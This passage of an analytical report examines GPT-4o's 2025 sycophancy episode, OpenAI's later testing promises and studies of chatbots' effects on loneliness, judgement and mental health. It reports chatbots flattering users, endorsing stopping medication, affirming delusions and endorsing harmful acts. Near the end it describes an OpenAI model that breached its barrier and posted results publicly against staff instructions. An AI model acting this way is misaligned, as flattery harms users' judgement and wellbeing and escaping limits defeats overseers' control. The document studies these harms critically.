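The only warning came from the "vibe checks". According to OpenAI, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Employees described a stronger warning to the reporters, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

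Both accounts can be true, since a team can discuss a problem without formally testing for it. But how specific the testers' concerns were matters for judging the decision to launch. OpenAI's managers had little to weigh against good test results if the testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong. But if the testers had named the fault, the managers knew what to look for and could have delayed the launch to measure it.

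OpenAI could have tested the update for sycophancy fairly easily. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public datasets made for the purpose. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to flatter people. The company still launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

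### Why users' approval could not reveal the fault

A test can catch a fault only if the fault worsens something the test measures. Flattery probably improved all the measurements in this A/B test, because people who enjoy a compliment are more likely to rate the reply well, prefer it to a plainer one and come back the next day. Testing on a hundred times as many users would have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the model, but it would not have shown whether the model was good for them.

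OpenAI had also trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, and then used such ratings to decide whether it was ready. Good ratings were therefore weak evidence of anything beyond the model's ability to earn them.

Many people nevertheless complained as soon as everyone had the update. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, whose opinions may have made little difference to an average. Time probably mattered too, since a compliment can be pleasant once and irritating by the twentieth, and a person choosing between two replies sees only one exchange. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly explains that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

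A longer A/B test of user approval might have shown that many users tire of flattery. It could still have missed the harm to those who don't, because someone whose anger or delusion the chatbot keeps endorsing may go on rating it highly for months.

### Did releasing and learning work?

A defender of iterative deployment can point out that OpenAI found the fault, which no formal test had caught, within two days of completing the rollout and reversed the update soon after. OpenAI also learned from the release that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier and had not been a main focus of its safety work.

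About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has not said how many talked with the faulty version, but it was the default for a very large number of them. If 300 million people used it and it gave dangerous encouragement to one in 100,000, that would be 3,000 people. Iterative deployment is easiest to defend when nobody could have foreseen a problem, but some testers had sensed this one, and the public mainly confirmed their suspicion.

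The chatbot was still sycophantic after OpenAI removed the update. The company went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before.

OpenAI adjusted GPT-4o's system prompt, but the model remained sycophantic. In August 2025 the version then in use scored 0.145 on a new sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.052 for the main model in GPT-5. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it in February 2026, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

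The process therefore worked for blatant sycophancy but much less well for the milder kind. Users publicly mocked the absurd praise, which forced a quick decision. A chatbot that was only somewhat too agreeable caused no such outcry, and it remained the default for more than three months after the rollback. The first reading is right about speed, but it is a poor defence of the launch, since OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy in April and did not.

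### What evidence of harm exists

The evidence about the April update is mostly conversations that users posted or reported. In one, the model endorsed a decision to stop medication, and in another it insisted that a user was a divine messenger. The conversations rarely show what the person did next. Some users may have been testing the chatbot, as the cereal cafe question suggests, and people are more likely to share a strange reply than an ordinary one.

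Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are much more serious, but they do not measure the effect of the April update. Adam Raine, for example, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update. Some of the others might have had crises even without a chatbot.

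Better evidence of harm is missing partly because OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people received dangerous encouragement from the update, or a follow-up of those who did. It could have compared people who had the updated model, HH, during the A/B test with people who had the older one, although a short test with a small group might have included too few serious cases to show a difference.

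Most slow harms take longer than the few days the update was live, so it probably made few people dependent by itself. But advice to stop taking a medicine can do damage in one evening. Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI told affected users that their conversations might have raised safety concerns. A general blog post would probably not reach someone who had believed the chatbot and had no reason to look for a correction.

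### What became of the promises

OpenAI promised the sycophancy tests, the launch-blocking checks on behaviour and the opt-in "alpha" phase. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, measure more closely how well models follow the Model Spec, and announce small updates more clearly.

OpenAI's announcements of updates have improved. In April 2025 it expected its update to be subtle and did not describe the update's known limitations. By August 2026 it was publishing a full system card for a routine change of ChatGPT's default models.

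What happened to the alpha phase is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners who tried the model on real tasks before its release. That stage is useful, but these partners differ from ordinary users who volunteer, and their feedback on work tasks may reveal little about how a chatbot responds to someone who confides in it.

OpenAI kept its promise on sycophancy tests most visibly with GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that engineers scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score both to train the model and to evaluate it. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. This addressed the main weakness of the April test, because OpenAI now measured sycophancy directly instead of relying on whether people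 liked the replies. The results still call for some caution, since a model trained to do well on one measure of sycophancy may improve less on others.

Fortune (2025) had reported that experts doubted small fixes would be enough and thought that fully solving sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies train models. The GPT-5 work was such a change, though it reduced the problem without eliminating it.

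Later cards contain less on sycophancy. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models, has a section on it. Both have tests for emotional reliance and mental health, which cover some of the most serious consequences of flattery, but a chatbot could pass those tests and still praise a reckless investment.

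OpenAI may still run sycophancy tests without publishing them. It has also built broader tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, including in personality and tone, and reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant. These overall figures don't show how many of the failures are flattery, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether the April problem is returning.

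Sycophancy can also be much more common on some subjects than on average. In 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier on conversations in which people had asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to results quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Users may have no outside facts to check the chatbot's answers against on these two subjects.

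OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance later than its promises might suggest. In May 2025 it was already researching the subject but had not made that research part of its release process. The new tests for emotional reliance and mental health did not yet exist when it launched GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company ran them on the August model only afterwards. The poor scores it published in October were therefore for a model the public had been using for weeks.

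The promise that behaviour problems can now block a launch is the hardest to check, because companies rarely announce the releases they stop for this reason. The delays made public in 2026 mostly concerned hacking and agents that exceeded their authority. The commercial pressure to favour engaging models also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

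In August 2026, OpenAI again released an update despite conflicting evidence. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke OpenAI's policy, three times the 3.3% for the latest version of the model it replaced. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm during its live experiments, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

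This decision was better founded than the one in April 2025 because OpenAI used the live experiments to look for bad replies as well as to measure user satisfaction. The new model also did better than the first version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which had scored 83.9%. But a live experiment on a small share of users might include too few conversations about self-harm to reveal even a threefold rise in bad replies. OpenAI's May 2025 promise seems to cover such a conflict between tests, but the company has not explained how large a decline on a self-harm test would block a launch.

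## What is known about effects on ordinary people, and how was it learned?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports a controlled trial in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. It was published ten months after GPT-4o's public release and a month before OpenAI released an update that made the model more flattering to users. Most of the other evidence about ordinary users came later.

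### Loneliness and contact with other people

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal, or anything the participant liked). On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the month, but they also socialised slightly less. The researchers could not attribute either change to ChatGPT because every participant used it. They noted that holidays or the time of year might explain both.

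*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, a multi-institution trial published in 2026, tested another product, the well-being app Flourish, over a university semester. Loneliness fell in the control group too, as one would expect while students settle in and make friends, but it fell significantly faster in the group with the app. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited Flourish with the whole decline.

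This trial also provides some of the better evidence that an AI product can help people. Students given the app became more resilient and felt a greater sense of belonging and closeness to their university, while the control group changed little. The researchers counted everyone assigned to the app, including those who hardly used it, so the result does not reflect only the keenest users. But Flourish is designed to improve well-being, and a general chatbot may not have the same effect.

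The ChatGPT trial can show how the effects of different versions of the chatbot compare. Among people who spent the same amount of time with it, those using either voice ended the month a little less lonely and less dependent than those using text. But people given the expressive voice chose to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and the advantage of voice faded with longer use. Someone who switches from text to voice would probably talk for longer too, so the net benefit is less clear than the comparison at equal time suggests.

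People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw others less and depended more on it. This was the most worrying result, but the researchers had not assigned anyone to heavy use, so heavy use may not have caused these differences. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are lonely before they ever try a chatbot, and half of the lonely people become heavy users, as do a tenth of the others. Of the 180 heavy users, 56% are lonely, compared with 12% of the 820 light users. Heavy users are more than four times as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot has made nobody lonelier.

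The trial also included few people who used ChatGPT as much as those in the most serious reported cases. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

### What happens when people stop

Researchers can study established users by paying some of them to go without AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that did this with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026, about three and a half years after the chatbot's release. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. Giving both groups a similar task made it harder for participants to guess what result the researchers expected. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants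 had sent ChatGPT any messages, including from their phones.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, and a change of this size would move a person in the middle of the range past about four people in 100. The 14-day group also reported more social support and more face-to-face contact. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. They worked about as many hours as the one-day group, though the researchers did not measure how much work they got done.

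The result is surprising because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so few of them were using it in place of a friend. Their written answers offer a possible explanation, which is that some asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues when they would normally have asked the chatbot. But only 7.7% of answers explicitly described turning to people in this way, and 42% described little or no change in the person's social life.

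The result should be treated as provisional. Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the one they found. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings. More of the 14-day group finished the study (86%, compared with 74%), perhaps because they could earn an $80 bonus and the others only $5.71. The effect was about the same size when the researchers adjusted for the difference in completion rates. The researchers recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out some of those most attached to it.

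Two weeks after the trial, among the 442 people who answered a further survey, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also said they were using AI less, but ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference in use between the groups. Two weeks without AI may have given people social habits that lasted after they went back to it, or it may only have changed how they described their lives.

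The lack of change in well-being fits earlier research. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. One experiment involved 1,506 people, 86.5% of whom returned a month later, and 2,028 people signed up for another, which studied repeated use. Zhao and colleagues list this paper among the studies that found limited evidence of changes in well-being over a few weeks.

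### A year with a companion chatbot

People who use chatbots for company might be affected differently, and over a longer period. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later and to confide in them more. People who were more involved with the chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

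This pattern is consistent with chatbots displacing friends, but the links were weak. The estimated drop in well-being from chatbot use through lost contact was about 0.02 standard deviations. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so someone might have lost friends for another reason and then turned to Character.AI. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not answer that survey, and their experience may have been better or worse.

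Other evidence suggests that distress often comes before dependence on chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. A chatbot could still make matters worse for someone who turned to it because they were unhappy. Together with the trial of people who stopped using chatbots, this suggests that unhappy people use chatbots more and that regular use also slightly reduces contact with others. The size of that reduction among the most dependent users is unknown.

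Companion chatbots have benefits too. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which the chatbots reduced loneliness, provided emotional support and helped users feel heard, and others that linked them to loneliness and problematic reliance. In their own survey, about 42% of those who still used chatbots after a year described theirs as a supportive companion. Abruptly losing a companion chatbot can also hurt users. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of one called Soulmate after it shut down, in which users compared the loss to the death of a loved one.

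### How flattery affects judgement

Researchers have studied the effects of sycophancy in better-controlled experiments than those of most other harms. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues) appeared in *Science* in March 2026. An earlier version appeared online in October 2025, five months after OpenAI withdrew the faulty update.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. The researchers' chart appears to show this difference in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every chosen post,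 but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. When users described harmful acts such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the acts 47% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in one of these Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either supported them or took the readers' view. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to flatter or to disagree.

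People who received flattery became more convinced that they were right. In the conversations about real conflicts, they rated their own conduct about one point higher on average, on a seven-point scale, than people whose chatbot disagreed, and they were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where willingness was 21% and 28% lower. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received a critical reply from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

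Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor whether people believed a human or an AI had written it significantly affected their judgements, so telling users they are talking to a machine would probably do little to protect them. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar advice. OpenAI had relied on the same kinds of approval when it launched the April update.

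The experiments had no neutral reply, because participants tended to read attempts at neutrality as agreement. They therefore compared flattery with disapproval, and part of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler. Shortly after people read a reply or finished a chat, the researchers measured what participants intended to do, but not whether anyone later made up with a friend. All the participants were in the United States, and other cultures may handle blame differently.

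Even so, this research weakens the claim that companies must release a system to learn how it affects people. A single session with each of 800 people was enough to detect an effect on how they judged a real quarrel. A company could run the same experiment on consenting adults before a major update, at least to learn about immediate effects like these.

### Learning and thinking

Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles on chatbots and mental health, published up to 2026. They found the strongest evidence of harm in people who hand mental work to a chatbot, who can end up doing that work less well themselves. Three experiments supported a causal link between handing over work in this way and weaker performance on later tasks. Some research also found impaired memory, but results on critical thinking were mixed.

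This matters most for students, since school essays are usually assigned for practice. A professional who delegates a routine task may lose a skill they no longer need. One study in the review found that people became worse at the task but better at checking the chatbot's work. Diel and colleagues caution that the experiments do not adequately control for other aids, such as calculators, and that nobody has yet studied the long-term effects.

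### OpenAI's estimates of people in crisis

OpenAI published the best-known figures on severe harm in October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated that, with 800 million weekly users at the time, the first group had about 560,000 people and the other two had about 1.2 million each. The groups can overlap, so adding the figures together would count some people twice.

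OpenAI made these estimates by writing detailed guides to the signs of each problem, consulting outside mental health experts about its definitions, and using the guides to identify such conversations among those of real users. It accepted some false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases. It warned that the estimates might change substantially as its methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable. Diel and colleagues note that nobody has independently verified the estimates.

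The figures also cover only a week at a time. Over a year, the number of people showing signs of suicidal planning could be little more than the weekly figure if the same people show them every week, or up to 52 times as large if different people do. OpenAI has not published a yearly figure, so outsiders can't tell whether a small group is in lasting trouble or a much larger group is passing through short crises.

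Even a perfect count would not show how the chatbot had affected these people. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, and 0.15% of them is 1.8 million. The table shows three invented cases in which the company would count 1.8 million people.

| Effect of the chatbot | People who would show signs without it | Cases it causes or prevents | Company's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 million | 0 | 1.8 million |
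| Causes a third of the cases | 1.2 million | 600,000 caused | 1.8 million |
| Prevents a quarter of the cases that would otherwise occur | 2.4 million | 600,000 prevented | 1.8 million |

The true effect could be any of these or something in between, and a chatbot could also save some people while harming others. To tell the first two cases apart, researchers would need a trial with about 78,000 people in each group. They would also have to look for the signs the same way in both groups, which is hard when one group has no chat logs. People may tell a chatbot about plans they would hide from a doctor or on a questionnaire, so the chatbot can increase the number of cases detected without increasing the number that occur.

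OpenAI used its measurements to improve the product. It estimated that a model update had led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in real conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and about 80% fewer in those about emotional reliance. Fewer bad replies will very likely help some people in crisis. But these figures again count replies, and the company did not report whether the users were doing better.

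Even less research on psychosis comes from outside the company. Diel and colleagues found only seven articles on the subject. Six were conceptual, and the other tested chatbots on simulated users who expressed delusions. It found that chatbots could reinforce delusions, especially when the user hinted at them instead of stating them openly. Individual cases can sometimes provide more information about cause, because investigators can read the whole conversation and interview the family. Some of those cases are now in court, and OpenAI says a California court has coordinated a number of them into a single proceeding.

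### Harm to people who never used the system

Almost all of this research studies users, but some of the people affected have never used a chatbot. In the experiments on flattery, half of the people who received flattering advice wrote a message with no apology or admission of fault. The person they had quarrelled with would have been worse off too. When someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of asking their mother, their mother also loses a conversation. Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness only in the people who gave up AI, so they could not see whether the friends and relatives those people turned to also felt less lonely or just had more questions to answer.

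Other harms to non-users are more direct. Around January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. A person could appear in such an image without having an xAI account or knowing the image existed, so no warning or setting for users could have protected them.

Testers could have found this fault in a closed test, without any trial, by giving the system a photograph of a consenting colleague and asking for a sexualised version. A test could not have shown how many people would make such requests or whom they would target.

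Measuring the harm after release is also difficult. A company can count the images its system produced, but one person might appear in hundreds of them, and copies can spread through private messages and other websites. A survey of users would reach the people who made the images but miss most of the people in them. Researchers would need to survey the general public, and even then they would miss victims who did not know the images existed.

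### What data gathered after release cannot show

Once a product is popular, researchers have trouble finding people to compare its users with. Almost half of the participants in the 2025 ChatGPT trial had already been using the text version at least a few times a week. Zhao and colleagues warn that as non-users become scarce, it will get harder to study what happens when people start using AI. The people who still avoid AI will also be unusual. They may be older, poorer or more wary of technology, or have jobs where AI is little use, and any of these could affect how lonely they are.

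Randomly choosing which users to ask to stop solves part of this problem. But stopping may not undo the effects of having started. A student who has had a chatbot write their essays for three years will not recover the lost practice in two weeks without it. People who stop also still live among people who use AI, so a friend they ask for advice may consult a chatbot. And if some users grieve for an AI companion they have given up, comparing those who stop with those who continue would mix the pain of stopping with the effects of use.

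The product can also change before researchers finish studying it. The 2025 trial tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated a month after the results came out. The *Science* study included GPT-4o among its 11 models, but OpenAI removed that model from the consumer version of ChatGPT six weeks before the journal published the study. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by testing models from seven developers, so their main result does not depend on one version.

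Some changes to a product improve the outcome under study. OpenAI, for example, later enabled ChatGPT to use safety summaries to recognise risks of self-harm or harm to others that become clear only over time. A researcher following suicidal users across that change would have averaged results from two different products. Companies have good reason not to delay a safety improvement for a study, but they could make the study possible by recording which version each user had and when, and sharing those records with researchers.

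Companies also hold the records. Fang and colleagues could analyse more than 300,000 messages from their trial, and four of the paper's 11 authors worked at OpenAI. The collaboration gave them unusually good data, and they reported unflattering results, but outsiders would trust the findings more if a group with no ties to the company repeated the work. Zhao and colleagues, who worked at universities, had to build their own blocking software and ask participants for their usage records. Private conversations are sensitive, so companies cannot simply publish them, and outsiders therefore cannot recalculate an estimate such as 0.15%.

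The outcomes that matter most usually happen away from the chatbot. If a user who has been writing about suicide stops sending messages, they may have recovered, moved to a rival chatbot or died, and the company's records would look the same in each case. Researchers can ask people about their lives, but the answers can be wrong, as when participants said they were using AI less but their ChatGPT records showed no clear difference. To study hospital admissions, school results or deaths, researchers would have to link usage records with hospital, school or government records, with the consent of the people concerned.

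### The state of the research

Most research on harm is still about what chatbots write or who uses them. Of the 29 articles in the review by Diel and colleagues about people using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested a chatbot's replies to prepared prompts. Of the 36 about dependence, 19 surveyed people once and looked for correlations, and only one was an experiment. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure dependence. Many borrow questionnaires on smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has properly checked the results against clinical diagnoses. One study in the review found light to moderate dependence in 76% of 1,000 users, but that figure may depend as much on the questionnaire as on the users.

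The review covers only harms, so it cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good, and its authors warn against reading it that way. They included articles that had not been peer reviewed and did not assess the quality of the studies. They also write that they found no randomised controlled trials, although elsewhere in the review they describe the MIT and OpenAI trial as one.

Evidence on benefits is also unsettled. Surveys in the review found that 24% to 49% of people who use language models use them for mental health. Diel and colleagues cite early reviews that found potential in supervised clinical tools, but most people who use language models for mental health use general chatbots with no clinician involved. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) described the clinical usefulness and safety of general-purpose models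 as still uncertain in August 2026. One survey in Diel and colleagues' review suggested that regular users seldom encounter harmful content. This is reassuring about typical use but doesn't show how chatbots affect people in rare crises.

The research community is growing, and the AI Psychological Research Coalition held a conference in October 2026, but a few groups have produced much of the evidence from experiments and long surveys. Researchers at Stanford University led the trial of people giving up AI, the survey of Character.AI users and the sycophancy experiments. That trial and the survey share several authors. Participants in the ChatGPT trial and the sycophancy experiments averaged about 40 years old, and evidence about teenagers comes mainly from surveys. The longest of the randomised trials, which tested Flourish, lasted a semester.

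## What would a staged release with a comparison group add?

Releasing a system to a small group first is a good way to catch faults in its behavior. In 2026 OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Instead, it followed a public benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier around it, and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on failures like this one, added monitoring, and then let staff use the model again. The company needed no comparison group to identify the fault, because the post could only have come from the model.

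Effects on people are harder to trace. A company could widen access from a thousand users to a million, watch carefully at each step, and still not know whether its chatbot had made anyone lonelier. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had the same limit. To measure an effect, the company has to choose at random who gets the new system now and who waits.

When a system is released without a comparison group, researchers have to build one afterwards. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users who engaged with companion chatbots with three other groups: 13,383 people who used general chatbots, 13,016 who used voice assistants, and 10,055 who had engaged with neither. The researchers collected people's posts from a year before and a year after. This is much better than no comparison, but people who seek out a companion may differ from the others in ways their posts do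 not show.

### Three ways to keep a comparison group

A company could run a closed trial by giving the new system to half of a group of volunteers and keeping the rest on the old one until the trial ends. OpenAI's promised "alpha" phase would become such a trial if the company randomly chose which of the people who opted in got the new model.

A company could also release the system in randomly ordered waves. Companies already release in waves, but they usually put paying customers or security specialists first. Paying users probably differ from free users in income and work, so comparing the two would show little about the system. Penda, which runs primary care clinics, used a random order in 2025 when it introduced an AI tool that checks clinicians' decisions. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), half of the clinicians in each clinic got the tool.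 For the others, the tool ran without showing its warnings, so Penda knew which ones they would have received.

Finally, a company could launch the system but keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a year. This resembles an A/B test, but it lasts much longer and measures how people's lives are going as well as how they rate the system. About 2.4 million people, or 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users, would be enough to detect a 10% rise in the rare signs of psychosis and mania discussed earlier. The company would have to keep the old model running and apply urgent safety fixes to both versions.

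| Design | When results arrive | Longest effect it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed trial of volunteers | Before release | The length of the trial | It delays the release, and volunteers may be unusual |
| Randomly ordered waves | During the release | The time between the first and last waves | The comparison ends when everyone has the system |
| Small group kept on the old version | After release | A year or more | Most of the public is already exposed |

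### A closed trial of 67,000 people

Suppose OpenAI wanted to find out before a launch whether a new model doubles the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania. As calculated earlier, it would need about 67,000 people, split into two equal groups. To allow for a fifth of participants dropping out, it would have to enrol 84,000.

The company would invite adult users in the app, explain the trial and ask for their consent. For eight weeks, one group would use the new model and the other the current one, without being told which they had. Staff could then check both groups' conversations for warning signs in the same way. Clinicians, who also would not know which model each person had, would interview the people whose conversations raised concern. Surveys would cover loneliness, time with friends and dependence. Because both groups would use a chatbot, the trial could not show whether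 using no chatbot would be better.

If the same people showed signs every week, the trial would have just enough cases to detect a doubling. If different people did so each week, the group using the old model would have about 190 cases over eight weeks, and the trial could detect a rise of about a third. For loneliness, it could detect a difference as small as 0.02 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI. A company that wanted to detect only an effect as large as theirs would need about 1,600 people per group.

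The researchers would have to choose their main outcomes before the trial. If they tested 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the new model changed nothing. They should also register the plan publicly, so that the company cannot quietly drop an unwelcome result.

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Court filings allege that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing, according to The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed, as ThePrint's *US filings allege Meta shut down internal research* (2025) reports. Outsiders could judge the two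 accounts more easily if Meta had published the study's plan and results.

An independent safety board, but not the company, would see each group's results during the trial. If the board checked them after two, four, six and eight weeks, and stopped the trial whenever the gap between the groups passed the 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm would rise to about 13%. Boards therefore often require much stronger evidence to stop early, such as a gap three times as large as chance would typically produce.

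Suppose that after four weeks clinicians had confirmed 60 cases with the new model and 30 with the old one. If the models were equally safe, each of the 90 cases would be as likely to occur in one group as in the other, and the gap would typically be about 9 (the square root of 90). The actual gap is 30, so the board would stop the trial and return everyone to the old model. It should stop sooner if the cause of a case is obvious, for instance if the model gave someone instructions for an overdose. It should also end the trial if the new model proved clearly safer, so that the other group could use it.

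A good result would not prove the model safe, because the trial could miss smaller or slower harms. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the gap in daily social contact between people who gave up AI and the comparison group was still growing during the second week. Differences in how competent and independent people felt did not appear until two weeks after the study ended. A company would therefore learn more by surveying participants again some months later.

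### How long it would take

Money would not be the main obstacle. Paying all 67,000 people $150 each would cost about $10 million. If the screening software wrongly flagged 1% of participants each week, clinicians would have to check about 670 extra people a week. At half an hour per check, that would take roughly nine full-time staff.

Recruitment could be slow. A health trial by Google enrolled 5,960 people in about 25 weeks, and at that pace it would take almost seven years to enrol 84,000. But a company can recruit much faster by inviting its own users. Business Today's *Switch off, feel better* (2026) reports that in 2020 university researchers working with Meta recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users for two trials. The researchers paid about 27% of participants $150 to leave the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to leave for one week.

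A company with a standing pool of volunteers and an approved plan might need two weeks to enrol people, eight for them to use the system, and three to confirm cases and analyse the data, or 13 weeks in total. A first trial might need another eight weeks for planning and ethical review, bringing the total to 21.

Companies often released flagship models 7 to 18 weeks apart in 2025 and 2026. With a seven-week gap, the next model would be ready before participants had finished their eight weeks. Even with an 18-week gap, a 13-week trial would take up most of the time between models. Some of the trial could overlap with other checks, but volunteers should not get a model until it has passed basic safety tests. A controlled trial of every new model is therefore impractical at the current pace.

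### Testing lasting features

Some features, such as ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, its voices, and the personas of companion chatbots, can last through several changes of the underlying model. A company could give memory to half of its volunteers and withhold it from the rest for six months. If it updated the model for both groups on the same day, the update would not spoil the comparison, because the groups would still differ only in memory.

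Memory is a good candidate for a staged release because, as Cha argues, harms may build up with a user's history. Zhao and colleagues found indirect evidence that history matters. Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while daily minutes of use made no detectable difference. People who signed up early may differ in other ways, but the finding is still a reason to study long-term use directly.

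Fang and colleagues have already run a trial of this kind for voice. Their results are probably a better guide to later voice products than a trial of one version of GPT-4o alone would be. But a feature can have different effects in different models, so a company would need to repeat a feature trial when it changed the model's personality substantially, though not after every improvement in coding.

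### What drug trials can teach

In Microsoft Research's podcast episode *AI Testing and Evaluation*, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes the stages of trials that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires before a company can sell a new drug. Healthy people usually take the drug first, so researchers can check for toxic effects. Researchers then give it to people with the disease, and often compare them with patients who do not get it. Large randomised trials follow, and the FDA relies heavily on them when deciding whether to approve the drug. Carpenter thinks companies would run fewer such trials if the agency could not block a drug's sale.

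An opinion piece in The Hill imagines a drug company promising "gradual iterative deployment" of its medicines and says nobody would take this seriously. The comparison with AI is useful for some parts of the problem and misleading for others.

People can consent to try an unproven chatbot much as they consent to try an unproven drug. Borrowing the idea of dose from drug trials could also help settle whether heavy use makes people lonelier, which the trial by Fang and colleagues left open. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a limit of 15 minutes a day, 45 minutes a day, or no limit. It would be wrong to make lonely people talk to a chatbot for hours, but capping their use is much easier to justify.

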